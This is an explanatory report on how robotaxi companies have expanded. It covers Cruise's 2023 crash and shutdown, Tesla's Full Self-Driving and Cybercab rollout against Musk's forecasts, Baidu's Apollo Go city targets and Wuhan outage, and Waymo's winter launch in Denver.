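Accounts of the DMV meeting conflict over whether Cruise showed the full video. In its suspension order, the California DMV (2023) wrote that the footage it saw ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned of the second movement from another government agency. Most of the Cruise employees present recalled playing the full video, though one agreed with the DMV. Quinn Emanuel thought Cruise had probably played or tried to play all of it, but a forensic search of the presenter's computer was inconclusive. Either way, Cruise did not tell the DMV that its car had dragged someone. San Francisco's transport, police and fire officials saw the video clearly that afternoon and immediately asked about the dragging, but they had no power over Cruise's permits.

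Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, and said the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead them. That conclusion deserves some caution, because the firm interviewed 88 current and former Cruise employees and contractors but no regulators. Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, also points out that the firm's clients were Cruise and GM, and that the report does not cover GM's internal discussions. In November 2024 Cruise admitted in a criminal case to submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. It had already accepted a $1.5 million civil penalty from NHTSA, after a review in which it also had to correct its reports on four other crashes.

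### From one city to all of them

The California DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment on 24 October 2023. Its reasons included that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information (*DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023). The order applied only in California, where Cruise could still test with safety drivers.

Cruise kept its driverless cars running in other states for about two days, then stopped them everywhere. It told NHTSA on 27 October that the pause was not a response to any new incident and that it wanted to rebuild public trust. Cruise later halted its supervised and manual driving across the country too. Passengers in Phoenix, Austin and Houston lost their service because of a crash in San Francisco, although no regulator in Arizona or Texas had ordered Cruise to stop.

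Cruise had good reason to stop. Vogt had counted on software developed in San Francisco working in other cities, but its faults carried over too. Cruise's cars in every city used the same collision software, so any of them might have pulled over with a person underneath. The November recall was for this fault and covered 950 units, according to NHTSA.

Opening one city at a time protects a company against local surprises, such as an odd junction or unfamiliar weather, but does little to protect it against a fault in software that the whole fleet shares or a loss of trust in its managers. Waymo's freeway halt in 2026 also extended beyond the places where its cars had gone wrong. Waymo could keep driving on city streets because the known failures had all happened on freeways, whereas Cruise's fault could appear on any street with pedestrians.

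Cruise's driving system, disclosure and expansion all failed in some way, but they did not matter equally. The software caused the dragging. The poor disclosure probably turned a serious setback into a shutdown, and Koopman likewise thinks the DMV arguably suspended Cruise more because it felt duped than because of the crash. The DMV had only limited the fleet after the fire engine collision in August. It might have acted more severely over the dragging even if Cruise had been candid, since the injuries were much worse. But Cruise had a software correction by early November, and could have offered it as a reason to let the cars return if the DMV had still trusted the company.

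The speed of expansion was a less direct cause. A fleet of ten cars could have had the same crash, although it would have been much less likely to meet such rare circumstances so soon. By Cruise's count, this was its first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles. But the company had not expanded its management well. Over 200 people passed through its online crisis room, different employees attended each briefing, and a paralegal was primarily responsible for the federal crash reports. The day after the crash, engineers and safety staff asked whether to ground the fleet until they could improve its ability to detect people under or near a car. Vogt and his chief operating officer decided against it, and Vogt called the crash an "edge case". The head of the DMV was at Cruise's offices that same day for a previously arranged meeting about putting more cars in San Francisco.

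### GM stops paying

Vogt resigned in November 2023, and Cruise cut 24% of its workforce the next month. When it resumed testing in 2024, Cruise no longer started with the hardest city. It chose Phoenix, Houston and Dallas, according to CleanTechnica's *Cruise And Its Parent Company, General Motors, Must Pay $1.5 Million Penalty*.

On 10 December 2024 GM (2024) announced that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxis and merge the company's engineers with its own. GM cited growing competition and the time and money it would need to expand the business. It would focus instead on Super Cruise, a driver-assistance system already available on more than 20 of its models, as Ford had turned to driver assistance after closing Argo. More than $10 billion had gone into Cruise since 2016, according to Rivard (2024), in *GM to Stop Robotaxi Development Work and Focus on Super Cruise*. By then Cruise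 had not carried a passenger in a driverless car for almost 14 months, during which Waymo had opened its services in San Francisco and Los Angeles to everyone.

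## Tesla: release everywhere by software update

GM and Ford fell back on driver assistance when they gave up on robotaxis. Tesla, the electric carmaker run by Elon Musk, has tried to turn driver assistance into driverless cars, an approach Google abandoned in 2013. It sells a system called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which follows a route, steers and brakes while the owner watches the road. Electrek's *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla’s self-driving* explains that Tesla trains the software on data from its customers' cars, and that the drivers remain legally responsible for them. Tesla plans to send out an update that lets owners stop watching the road once the software no longer needs supervision.

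Musk told analysts in October 2025 that a software update would make millions of Teslas already on the road self-driving, according to AlphaStreet's *Tesla Inc (TSLA) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025). Another Tesla executive had gone further a year earlier, saying on a call covered by The Information, "All our vehicles today are Robotaxis." Owners would also supply much of the taxi fleet by renting out their cars when they did not need them, so Tesla would not have to pay for every vehicle itself.

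### A system for nearly every road

Waymo can leave a difficult junction out of its service area and add it a year later. Tesla's customers already live all over the country, and each would expect the update to work on the streets around their home. Tesla would therefore need something close to Level 5, or at least a Level 4 system with limits so loose that owners rarely noticed them.

*特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华* (苏, 2026) reports that Tesla had 1.74 million active FSD subscriptions in the third quarter of 2026. If all those cars began driving unsupervised on the same day, and each drove 30 miles a day, they would pass Waymo's lifetime total of 270 million miles in less than a week. No city-by-city service could grow that fast. But a fault that caused one crash in every ten million miles, which a fleet of a dozen taxis might not encounter for years, would cause about five crashes a day across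 all those Teslas.

Tesla's main technical choices suit a general release. Its cars rely on cameras and have no lidar, which WJR's *Can Robotaxis Handle Michigan Winters?* (2026) describes as a bet that cheaper cars will make large fleets affordable. The saving matters even more if Tesla must put the same equipment in every car it sells, including those whose owners never pay for FSD.

The cars also drive without the detailed maps that Waymo makes before it opens a city. Surveying the streets and keeping the maps current is manageable for a few dozen cities but much harder for every road in a country. Tesla instead trains a neural network "end to end" to turn camera images into steering and braking commands. In principle, a car that drives this way needs no preparation for a street it has never been on.

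Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's vice-president of AI, defended these choices on an earnings call in July 2026, saying that "so-called experts" had always insisted on lidar, radar, detailed maps "and the entire kitchen sink" (transcript from AllMind, 2026).

The plan also depends on the computers in cars that Tesla has already sold. Some have an older version, Hardware 3, and a question about upgrading it was among the five most popular with shareholders before the October 2026 earnings call. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* that Tesla skipped the question. If those cars need a new computer, a software update alone will not make them driverless.

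### Musk's forecasts

Musk has been giving dates for driverless Teslas since 2016. The last forecast in the table is Tesla's current target for customers' cars.

| Made | Forecast | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2016 | A Tesla will drive itself from Los Angeles to New York as a demonstration | End of 2017 | Tesla did not make the drive by then |
| April 2019 | More than a million robotaxis on the road | 2020 | Tesla had no robotaxi service until June 2025 |
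| October 2024 | Production of the Cybercab, a two-seat robotaxi | Before 2027 | The Cybercab began carrying passengers in September 2026 |
| January 2025 | Paid rides without supervision in Austin | June 2025 | Service opened in June, with an employee in each car |
| July 2025 | Autonomous ride-hailing for about half the US population, "probably" | End of 2025 | Service in two metropolitan areas, with about 3% of the population |
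| July 2025 | Owners can add their own cars to the robotaxi network, "confidently" | 2026 | In October 2026 Tesla moved this to 2027 |
| October 2025 | Service in eight to ten metropolitan areas | End of 2025 | Two |
| 2026 | Widespread unsupervised driving | End of 2026 | Eight cities in two states by mid-November |
| October 2026 | Unsupervised driving in customers' cars, inside robotaxi zones | Second quarter of 2027 | Not yet due |

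Musk's most ambitious forecast after the service opened was that it would reach half the US population. Bloomberg's *Tesla’s Robotaxis Are Nowhere Near Musk’s Outlandish Vision* (2026) notes that he made it several weeks after the Austin launch and named California, Nevada, Arizona and Florida as the next states. To meet it, Tesla would have had to open in more than 30 of the largest metropolitan areas in about five months. By October, Musk had cut the target to eight to ten areas, as Longport reported, but at the end of the year passengers could ride only in Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area.

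Musk sounded more confident about customers' cars. "I'm not sure when next year, but confidently next year," he said in July 2025, according to Fortune (2025). Fifteen months later, Tesla was aiming for the second quarter of 2027 and planned to do it by adding owners' cars to its own geofenced fleet, Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones*. The new forecast was also much narrower, since owners outside the zones would get nothing from it.

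Musk has predicted launch dates more accurately than he has predicted when the cars could drive without supervision, or how many places they would then reach. The Austin service opened in the month he had named, and the Cybercab joined it on schedule, according to Jewiss (2026), in *Tesla Launches Its Self-Driving Cybercab Right On Time (Sort Of)*. Tesla could meet the Austin date by putting an employee in the car, but that would not help it keep a promise to serve half the country without supervision.

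### What opened in Austin

Tesla first tried ride-hailing on its own staff. By October 2024, employees in the Bay Area could summon a car through a development app, with a safety driver at the wheel (Fortune, 2024). The public service began in Austin the following June with only 10 to 12 Model Y cars, according to Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*. Tesla hand-picked the first riders and kept the cars within part of the city.

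A Tesla employee, whom the company called a safety monitor, sat in the front passenger seat to watch the road and intervene if needed. The driver's seat was empty, but in terms of passenger safety, this arrangement was closer to Waymo's supervised rides of 2017 than to its public opening in 2020.

According to Elluswamy, Tesla ran its first cars without monitors in Austin around the end of 2025. It opened unsupervised service in Dallas and Houston in April 2026, according to its *TSLA Q1 2026 Update* (2026). By late July it was running in six cities in Texas and Florida without anyone from the company aboard. Removing monitors from the whole Austin fleet took longer. On 20 August, 14 months after service opened there, Bonk (2026) reported in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* only that the whole fleet appeared to be running without monitors.

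The Cybercab began carrying passengers in Austin on 3 September. It has no steering wheel or pedals, so nobody inside can take over in the ordinary way. Tesla self-certifies that the car meets federal safety standards, and NHTSA has sent the company 21 questions about that certification. Tesla asked for more time to answer, and 苏 reports that the regulator gave it only 30 days, until 30 October.

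### The service in November and December 2026

Fort Worth became the seventh city with unsupervised rides on 2 November, according to IT之家's *特斯拉Robotaxi沃斯堡上线，无安全员服务开启* (2026). The other six were Austin, Dallas, Houston, Miami, Orlando and Tampa. Tesla had not added a city for about three months, although Elluswamy had said in July that the time needed to launch in a new city would "trend towards zero". San Antonio had joined by 19 November, when Kothari's *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas* included it in a list of cities.

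That list also included the Bay Area, where Tesla's cars still carried drivers. Kothari attributes this to California's rules, which require permission to remove them. However, Waymo removed its drivers under the same rules, so they do not fully explain why Tesla lacked permission.

The fleet had passed 1,300 vehicles by 2 December, according to the crowd-sourced Robotaxi Tracker count that Kothari cites. This was more than a hundred times the number at the service's launch 18 months earlier. Kothari does not separate supervised cars from those with nobody from Tesla aboard, so 1,300 is an upper limit for the driverless fleet. Most of the vehicles were in Texas and Florida. The Cybercab was running only in Austin and Dallas, and Tesla had announced a Miami launch for 10 December.

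Tesla's mileage grew even faster than its fleet. The company had reported 380,000 unsupervised miles in late July, and it announced its first million on 3 September, according to James (2026), in *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*. By the end of that month the total was about two million miles. On 2 December Tesla announced ten million "autonomous" miles without saying whether it had counted supervised ones. If all ten million were unsupervised, weekly mileage must have kept growing by about 20% a week through the autumn. Musk had spoken in July of "more than 10%", but the September figures suggest a rate near 20%, so the higher rate is possible.

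Tesla's ten million miles are less than 4% of Waymo's total. Tesla reached that distance far sooner after its first public rides than Waymo did, though it started after Waymo had shown that such a service could work.

Musk has a personal interest in a very large fleet. The pay package that shareholders approved in November 2025, worth up to $1 trillion, includes a target of one million robotaxis in operation. He has said that Tesla plans to eventually have two million Cybercabs in the United States. Tesla's Texas factory had installed capacity for somewhat more than 125,000 Cybercabs a year in the autumn of 2026, so building two million at that rate would take almost 16 years. Tesla can add capacity, but it has little reason to until it can send the cars to more places.

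### The "false summit"

In August 2026 Waymo published *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, which argues against trying to reach full autonomy by improving a driver-assistance system. It does not mention Tesla, but Tesla is the obvious target. Waymo calls this approach a "false summit", a peak that looks like the top of the mountain until the climber reaches it.

The argument is that human supervision can limit what a company learns about its cars. A careful driver who sees a cyclist wobble may brake before the car has to respond. The company then has a record of a safe trip but does not know what the car would have done alone. Waymo says that driving without a human reveals situations that people might "unconsciously smooth over". More supervised miles would not necessarily fix this, since drivers would keep smoothing over the same kinds of situation.

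Waymo also objects to Tesla's equipment. Lidar measures the shape of the surroundings precisely, and radar can detect things through heavy rain, fog or dust that would hide them from a camera. Waymo treats a detailed map as a kind of memory, which helps most when visibility is poor. It also uses a separate system that checks each path the software proposes against physical limits and traffic laws, and can reject it, rather than letting one neural network turn images directly into steering.

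Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice-president of onboard software, said that Waymo had tried purely end-to-end systems and found that they could not meet "our safety bar at the scale that we operate". Axios, which interviewed him for *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), points out that the standards he wants the industry and its regulators to adopt would favour Waymo, which has spent more than 15 years collecting the experience it now says everyone needs.

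Tesla argues that its approach will be cheaper and spread faster. Elluswamy said that each new city already took "relatively less effort", and that Tesla would eventually open whole states at once. If he is right, Waymo's lead in cities matters much less than it seems, because Tesla could match years of local preparation with a single software improvement. Electrek made this argument in August but saw "no clear evidence that's happening". It noted that Waymo drove 380,000 miles in a day, and that by some counts Tesla's fleet had shrunk.

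The fleet grew a great deal in the following three months, so that part of the criticism is out of date. The false-summit argument is also weaker now that software that began as driver assistance carries passengers in eight cities with nobody from Tesla in the car. Tesla is now collecting the driverless miles that Waymo says Tesla lacked. Waymo's extra sensors don't guarantee safe driving, since its cars had all of them when they drove into closed freeway construction zones that spring.

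It is much less clear whether Tesla's cars are safe enough to be released everywhere. Elluswamy said that there had been "zero notable incidents" in the first 380,000 unsupervised miles, and that the only reports were of others hitting stationary Teslas. Urmson estimated that human drivers make one crash-causing mistake per 100,000 miles, which would be about four in that distance. Tesla's record is mildly encouraging if the company counts minor crashes as "notable". Even ten million miles would be far too few to judge the risk of deaths, as was true for Waymo in 2018.

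### Tesla's own stages

In practice Tesla has opened its robotaxi service in much the same order as Waymo. Employees rode first, then selected members of the public with a monitor in the car, and Tesla removed the monitors later. It did this in one city before others, and began in states with few restrictions. The Cybercab is also rolling out city by city, starting in Austin, then Dallas two and a half months later, with Miami next.

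On Tesla's earnings call in July 2026, Musk gave a reason for expanding slowly that would apply to any robotaxi company: "If we injure even one person, it'll be worldwide headline news." He expected regulators to clamp down immediately after such an injury. StatementDog's *特斯拉 (TSLA) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), a summary of the same call, gives reliability as the main condition for expansion. Each step therefore depended on how the cars had performed, though Musk still gave dates for the later steps.

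Unlike Waymo, Tesla limits only unsupervised driving by city. It already sells supervised FSD across the country and in nine European Union countries, and it can send a new version to customers in all those places. Tesla could therefore learn how its software handles a town's streets long before starting an unsupervised service there, but only with a human present, so Waymo's objection still applies.

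Regulation explains why Tesla chose Texas and Florida, but not which areas it chose to serve within them. It extended its Austin service to the suburbs of Round Rock and Cedar Park only around the start of December 2026, although the same state rules had applied there all along. Tesla may have been waiting for more cars or places to charge them. It may also have had less confidence in the software on those roads, which would mean the system was not yet as general as the plan requires.

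The terms for private buyers are harder to reconcile with the original plan. In November 2026 Tesla began inviting selected customers to order a Cybercab for $29,990 plus a compulsory $299 monthly subscription. The car will drive only where Tesla already runs its robotaxi service, in parts of Texas and Florida, according to Potter's *Tesla Cybercab Orders Open At $29,990. Subscription Is Mandatory*. Tesla planned to start deliveries in Austin in December.

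Muller (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab*, found further restrictions in the sales agreements. Tesla can change the approved areas after the sale. Owners may not use the car for ride-hailing without Tesla's authorisation, and generally may not lend it unless they ride along. They also need permission to sell it, and face a penalty of at least $50,000 if they sell without asking.

In 2016 the blogger objected to a similar idea, a car sold to households that would drive itself only in certain places. Owners will presumably charge and clean their own Cybercabs, so a shortage of depots cannot fully explain why Tesla limits where the cars can drive. Tesla may want staff nearby to collect a stranded car, since it has no steering wheel. If that isn't the reason, the most likely one is that Tesla does not yet trust the car to drive everywhere.

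## Baidu: a target counted in cities

Baidu, the Chinese search company that had invested with Ford in the lidar maker Velodyne, set its target as a number of cities, whereas Tesla planned to reach every city at once. On 17 November 2021 Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, told analysts that the company's robotaxi service, Apollo Go, had "an ambitious goal to expand operations into 65 cities by year 2025" and 100 by 2030, according to StatementDog's transcript of the call, *百度 (BIDU) 2021 Q3 法說會逐字稿*. Global Times reported that he gave the same numbers in a letter to staff.

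The service was then running in Beijing, Shanghai, Guangzhou, Changsha and Cangzhou (Baidu, 2021). To meet its target, Baidu had to reach 13 times as many cities in about four years. It may have thought this realistic because it already sold traffic-management systems to 24 Chinese cities, so it knew many of the officials whose permission it would need.

Li did not define what Baidu had to offer in a city for it to count toward the target. He described the first five cities as "opened to the public", which suggests that people had to be able to hail a ride there. But Baidu could charge fares only in parts of Beijing and Cangzhou, and its cars generally still carried safety drivers. NBC San Diego carried a CNBC report that Baidu planned to launch its "driverless taxi service" in 100 cities. Li had promised only to expand operations, which Baidu could do with safety drivers in all its cars.

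### The record against the target

Baidu missed the 2025 target by a wide margin on any definition. It said Apollo Go covered 22 cities worldwide in October 2025 and 28 when it reported its results for the second quarter of 2026, so the service almost certainly ended 2025 with fewer than half of the 65. *百度Q3财报* (杨, 2026) reports that it had reached 30 by October 2026. To reach 100 by the end of 2030, it would need to add about 17 a year, roughly twice the number it added in the previous 12 months.

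Baidu's quarterly ridership grew 27-fold in four years, while the number of cities rose a little more than fourfold. Passengers took 115,000 rides in the third quarter of 2021 and 3.1 million in the third quarter of 2025, up 212% from a year earlier, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese Internet Giant Baidu Turns Profits Into USD1.6 Billion Loss*.

The city count also does not show how much the service advanced. Cities added in 2021 usually had supervised rides, but by October 2025 Baidu had removed the safety drivers from its cars in every mainland Chinese city where it operated. It was in far fewer cities than it had promised, but most of them had a more advanced service than the original five had offered.

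Growth seems to have slowed in 2026. Apollo Go's cars drove about 34 million kilometres in the third quarter, by 杨's account. That was below the quarterly average of more than 37 million for the year to October, when their cumulative distance rose by about 150 million kilometres. Baidu was in more than twice as many cities as Waymo, but Waymo's cars drove nearly 54 million kilometres that summer in California alone.

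Li now appears to care less about the number of cities. On the November 2026 earnings call, he said Apollo Go would concentrate on the cities with the strongest demand and commercial potential, and use its cars more intensively, according to Huxiu's *百度萝卜快跑Q3财报* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese business site. This is probably a better plan than the one he announced in 2021, but it makes reaching 100 cities by 2030 less likely.

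### What the 30 cities include

Baidu's results for the third quarter of 2026 describe four places at very different stages, and Huxiu notes that all of them count towards the 30.

| Place | Apollo Go's stage in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|
| Shenzhen | Driverless commercial service, with orders up about 170% in a quarter |
| Dubai | Driverless commercial service, with the fleet doubled |
| Hong Kong | Driverless tests on the island that contains the airport |
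| London | Road tests with safety staff in the cars |

Londoners could not hail an Apollo Go. Trials began on 28 July in Brent, one of the city's 32 boroughs, according to EconoTimes' *Lyft and Baidu Target 2027 for Apollo Go Robotaxi Rides in London* (2026). Baidu and its partner Lyft hope to offer public rides and remove the safety staff in 2027, if regulators agree, but have set no launch date. Lyft would take bookings and run the daily service, while Baidu would supply the cars and technical support. TechNode's *China's Robotaxi enters London for first time* (2026) reports that Baidu is also testing in London with Uber.

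Switzerland may have joined the list at an even earlier stage of deployment. Yicai Global included a new deployment there among the 22 cities of October 2025, but FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) dates Baidu's public-road tests with PostBus, a Swiss bus operator, to June 2026. If both reports are right, Baidu was counting a Swiss location about eight months before those tests.

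Baidu has expanded its driverless network in the Gulf, but not in London. It had permits for driverless commercial service in Abu Dhabi by November 2025, and it widened its service area in Dubai the following summer.

Service areas can differ just as much in size. In June 2023 Baidu won permission to charge for driverless rides in Shenzhen, but only in Pingshan, a district on the city's eastern edge. Shenzhen would still have counted as one city if the permit had covered all of it. The 170% rise in orders three years later did not increase the number of cities either, although it was probably worth more to Baidu than another test site. Huxiu cautions that the rise is hard to interpret because Baidu did not disclose how many cars it had in Shenzhen or how many trips each one made.

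### How a Chinese city opens

In China, unlike in California, a city or one of its development zones usually decides where a company may begin. It designates an area, approves a number of cars and issues permits for one stage at a time. Huxiu lists separate approvals for removing the safety driver, using more roads, charging fares and adding cars.

Companies may also remove the safety driver in stages. In April 2022 Beijing allowed Baidu to carry passengers in a designated area with nobody in the driver's seat, as long as an employee sat in the front passenger seat. Tesla used the same arrangement in Austin three years later. In the next stages the employee leaves the car and supervises it remotely.

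In December 2023, the transport ministry issued national guidelines that set conditions for that last step. A fully automated taxi may rely on a remote safety officer if the city government consents and the car stays within a designated area. The company must have at least one officer for every three cars, which limits how much it can save by removing the driver.

A city can therefore limit a company to a small trial for as long as it wants. The system also encourages companies to enter more cities, because a first permit, which may cover only a few cars in one district, is easier to get than permission to run a large service. In November 2021, Baidu had 411 permits for autonomous driving and served five cities.

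### Wuhan

Wuhan, a city of about 14 million people in central China, shows how far a service can grow under these rules. Baidu began charging for driverless rides there in August 2022. It started with five cars, which could run between 9 a.m. and 5 p.m. in 13 square kilometres of the Wuhan Economic and Technological Development Zone, an industrial district southwest of the centre. By the summer of 2024, journalists reported a fleet of 400 to 500 cars.

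The service area eventually reached 3,000 square kilometres (nearly 1,200 square miles), according to FintecDaily. That is about 230 times the original zone and five times the area Waymo covered around Phoenix at the end of 2023. The Wuhan service became Baidu's largest driverless service in China, with each car making up to 20 trips a day at its peak.

Li said in August 2025 that Apollo Go was breaking even on each car in Wuhan. Huxiu explains that this counts only direct operating costs, so the business as a whole could still be losing money. A cheaper car, the sixth-generation RT6, had helped. It cost 204,600 yuan (a little under $30,000) when Baidu introduced it in 2024, 60% less than the previous model.

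Huxiu mainly argues that Baidu cannot simply copy this result elsewhere. Baidu can move its software and cars to another city, but it has to find enough passengers there, get permits, and build a new network for charging, repairs and rescue. It also needs the right number of cars to avoid both long waits and idle vehicles. This partly explains why Baidu fell so far short of 65 cities, since it would have had to do this local work in each one even if the software had been ready.

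### The outage of 31 March 2026

On the evening of 31 March 2026, Apollo Go cars stopped in traffic across Wuhan. *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, puts the number at 80 to 100, while the AI Incident Database's *Entity* page on Baidu gives it as at least 100. Some stopped on the city's ring roads, where other drivers rear-ended them. One passenger was stuck on an elevated road for nearly two hours. The car's emergency button did not bring help, and the police had to get the passenger out. The police reported no injuries.

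凤凰网 reported that the cars stopped where they were because they had lost contact with Baidu's cloud servers. The police had called it a system failure in their preliminary finding, and Baidu had not published its own explanation by early September. An industry insider quoted by FintecDaily defended stopping as a safety measure, and compared the cars with the Waymos that stopped in San Francisco during the December 2025 power cut.

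The defence has some merit, since a car that cannot continue safely should stop, but the middle of a ring road is rarely a safe place to stop. The connection was also a single point of failure for many cars. Chinese officials evidently saw this as a problem. In June they finished drafting a compulsory national standard that would require a car to handle the situation with its own systems if its connection is unstable or remote assistance fails.

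Baidu stopped taking orders throughout Wuhan the next day. The service has returned slowly, and accounts of its return conflict. 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) reported on 3 August that people could hail the cars again in three districts. A month later, FintecDaily found that passengers were completing trips in the development zone, while people in the Caidian district waited a long time and got no car. The busy centre still had no service. But Huxiu reported that in November local officials told residents Apollo Go was running road tests in the development zone to prepare for a phased return of commercial service. The summer rides may have been part of a trial, or Baidu may have had to withdraw the service again.

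More than four years after it first charged for driverless rides, Baidu was gradually returning to the district where it had started. Its city count still rose from 28 to 30 while its largest Chinese service was closed or barely running.

### A halt for every company

The outage also affected other companies. Bloomberg reported in late April, citing unnamed sources, that China had stopped issuing new licences for Level 4 vehicles. Three national agencies, including the industry ministry, had called in officials from cities with robotaxi trials and told local governments to carry out inspections, according to The Star's republication of the report, *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026). The suspension prevented companies from adding cars to their fleets, starting new trials or entering more cities, according to The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle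 permits after Baidu outage Bloomberg News reports*. Reuters could not verify the report at the time, and the ministries did not respond to its questions.

The halt lasted about three months and was apparently over by 23 July, when San Vicente (2026) reported in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* that permits were in force again. When California suspended Cruise in 2023, Waymo could keep expanding there. In China, a fault in one company's cars in one city delayed the whole industry, even though local governments normally control the stages. A forecast for any Chinese robotaxi company therefore depends partly on how reliable its competitors' cars are.

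### Targets counted in cars

Baidu's two main Chinese rivals, Pony.ai and WeRide, state their targets in vehicles. In November 2025 Pony.ai expected to have more than 1,000 robotaxis by the end of that year and more than 3,000 by the end of 2026, while WeRide was aiming for tens of thousands by 2030. Sending a few test cars to a new country does little to inflate such a total. But the halt of 2026 threatened these targets more directly than Baidu's, because it stopped companies from adding cars even in cities where they already had a service. A fleet total also doesn't measure how much the cars are used. It would still include most of Baidu's Wuhan cars, which were sitting under covers in remote car parks in July 2026. Pony.ai has published better evidence of use. Its newest robotaxis in Shenzhen averaged 23 orders and 338 yuan in net revenue a day when they began to cover their operating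 costs in February 2026, according to Huxiu. That is only about $2 a ride, so each car has to stay busy.

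## Denver and Detroit: opening where it snows

Until September 2026, Waymo had no commercial service in a city that gets much snow. Nashville, the coldest of its cities, averages less than five inches of snow a year, while Denver averages about 56, according to The Next Web's *Waymo opens driverless rides in Denver, San Diego and Tampa*. In *Is Waymo ready for winter?*, Hawkins (2025) described this as a deliberate strategy of keeping to warmer, drier places such as Phoenix, Los Angeles, Atlanta and Austin. He also reported that Waymo's chief winter weather expert told a company meeting that the cars would have to handle snow if Waymo wanted new markets.

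Waymo had therefore opened its cities in roughly the order Urmson predicted in 2016, starting with those that have fair weather. But Atlanta fits that order badly because it gets more rain in a year than Seattle. In 2026, floods in warm cities caused Waymo far more visible trouble than snow did.

### What winter does to the car

Waymo's own account of its winter programme, *Creating an all-weather Driver* (October 2025), explains the company's methods but does not give failure rates.

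Snow interferes with the sensors first. Slush or ice on a lens can block a camera or lidar completely. Falling flakes reflect laser pulses and fill the space ahead of the car with false points, as heavy rain and spray also can. To clear blocked lenses, Waymo uses an automatic cleaning system with heating elements, which it says lets a car keep serving passengers without pulling over. For snow in the air, Waymo relies on combining cameras, radar and lidar. Radar is the least affected of the three but gives the coarsest picture.

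Snow also covers lane markings. Human drivers usually follow the tracks of the car in front, and on a snowy three-lane road they may form two lanes that don't line up with the markings underneath. A robotaxi that kept to its mapped lane could then get in other drivers' way. Waymo says its software takes into account what other road users are doing and adapts to blocked roads and detours, which may include following other cars' tracks in the snow.

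Snow can also make a car's map outdated, a problem Urmson stressed in 2016. The car can probably still work out its position from buildings and traffic lights, which stay where the map has them. Waymo mentions that snow piling up along roadsides complicates driving, but does not explain how its cars handle a lane that has become narrower than the map shows.

Snow also makes it harder to stop. A car travelling at 30 mph needs about 45 feet to brake to a stop on dry asphalt, but about 150 feet on packed snow, which offers less than a third of the grip. Because braking distance depends on the square of the speed, slowing to 15 mph cuts the distance on snow to just under 40 feet. The car has to slow down before it needs to stop suddenly. Waymo says its software can tell snow, slush, ice and ordinary road surface apart, and that the car reduces its speed, acceleration and braking when it detects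 less traction. Each car also shares what it learns about conditions with the others in its city, which should help later cars more than the first one to reach an icy bridge.

By October 2025 Waymo had driven "tens of thousands of miles" in snow, including in upstate New York, Michigan's Upper Peninsula and the Sierra Nevada. It tested in Truckee, a California mountain town that gets over 200 inches of snow a year, according to The Colorado Sun. The company also practised losing traction on ice at closed test sites and simulated rare events, such as heavy snow in New Orleans. By then its cars had driven more than 100 million miles without a driver, so the snow mileage equalled less than 0.1% of that. Waymo presumably chose the snow miles for their difficulty, which makes them more useful than ordinary miles, but they are still few for finding rare failures.

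Morteza Lahijanian, an engineer at the University of Colorado Boulder who develops algorithms for autonomous systems, told the Denver Gazette (2025) that he was excited at first about Waymo's arrival but then had doubts about the weather. He wondered how the sensors would read signs covered in snow, and whether hail would damage the equipment on the roof. Waymo's account partly addresses the first question but does not mention hail, a serious problem in Denver in spring and summer.

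### Denver before the snow

In September 2025, Waymo began testing in Denver and collecting three-dimensional data on the city's streets. The following winter was Denver's hottest and driest in nearly a century, Metzger reported in Westword, a Denver newspaper, so the cars had hardly any snow to practise in. Waymo told the television station Denver7 that this mattered little because "what one vehicle learns benefits the entire fleet", whether that vehicle was driving through snowstorms in Minneapolis or a record freeze in Florida.

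This is a reasonable answer for problems that are much the same in every city, such as driving on ice. It is less convincing for local matters, such as which side streets the city leaves unploughed and where the ploughs push the snow. Because the winter was mild, Waymo's staff also had little chance to practise keeping a whole Denver fleet clean and charged in the cold.

That winter Waymo added the Ojai, a boxy electric van made by the Chinese manufacturer Zeekr, to the Jaguars it had been testing. The Ojai carries Waymo's sixth-generation system, which the company designed for harsher winters. Waymo's move into snowy cities therefore depended on both new equipment and more driving experience.

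On 8 July 2026, *No-mo drivers* (Metzger, 2026) reported that fully autonomous rides would begin "in a matter of weeks". Rides for Waymo employees did begin that month, but the public still could not ride in early August, when *Driverless Waymos are now cruising around Denver* (Krystal 93, 2026) described the employee trips. By 21 August, dozens of Ojais had been carrying employees for more than a month and often drove with nobody inside, according to *Waymo cars will land in Denver “soon”* (Chuang, 2026).

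Forecasts of when public rides would start differed within the same week. On 19 August, Metzger (2026), in *We tried Denver's new Waymo self-driving taxis*, gave the end of the year as the expected start. Two days later, Chuang quoted a Waymo spokesman who said "very soon" but had no exact date. Waymo took its first public riders on 1 September.

Waymo chose its first Denver riders from the "tens of thousands" of residents who had downloaded the app, and planned to add more over time. *Waymo will offer public rides in Denver starting Tuesday* (Prentzel, 2026) reports that dozens of cars covered 60 square miles, including most of the city but not the airport. Waymo invited these first riders almost exactly a year after its first tests in Denver.

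### The missing winter test

Waymo carried its first Denver riders weeks before the city usually has its first snow. It is unclear whether Waymo ran, reduced or stopped the service when snow arrived in the winter of 2026–27, or what rule it would apply. In its October 2025 account, Waymo promised "clear guidelines about when our vehicles will operate based on local conditions", but did not say how much snow or ice would be too much.

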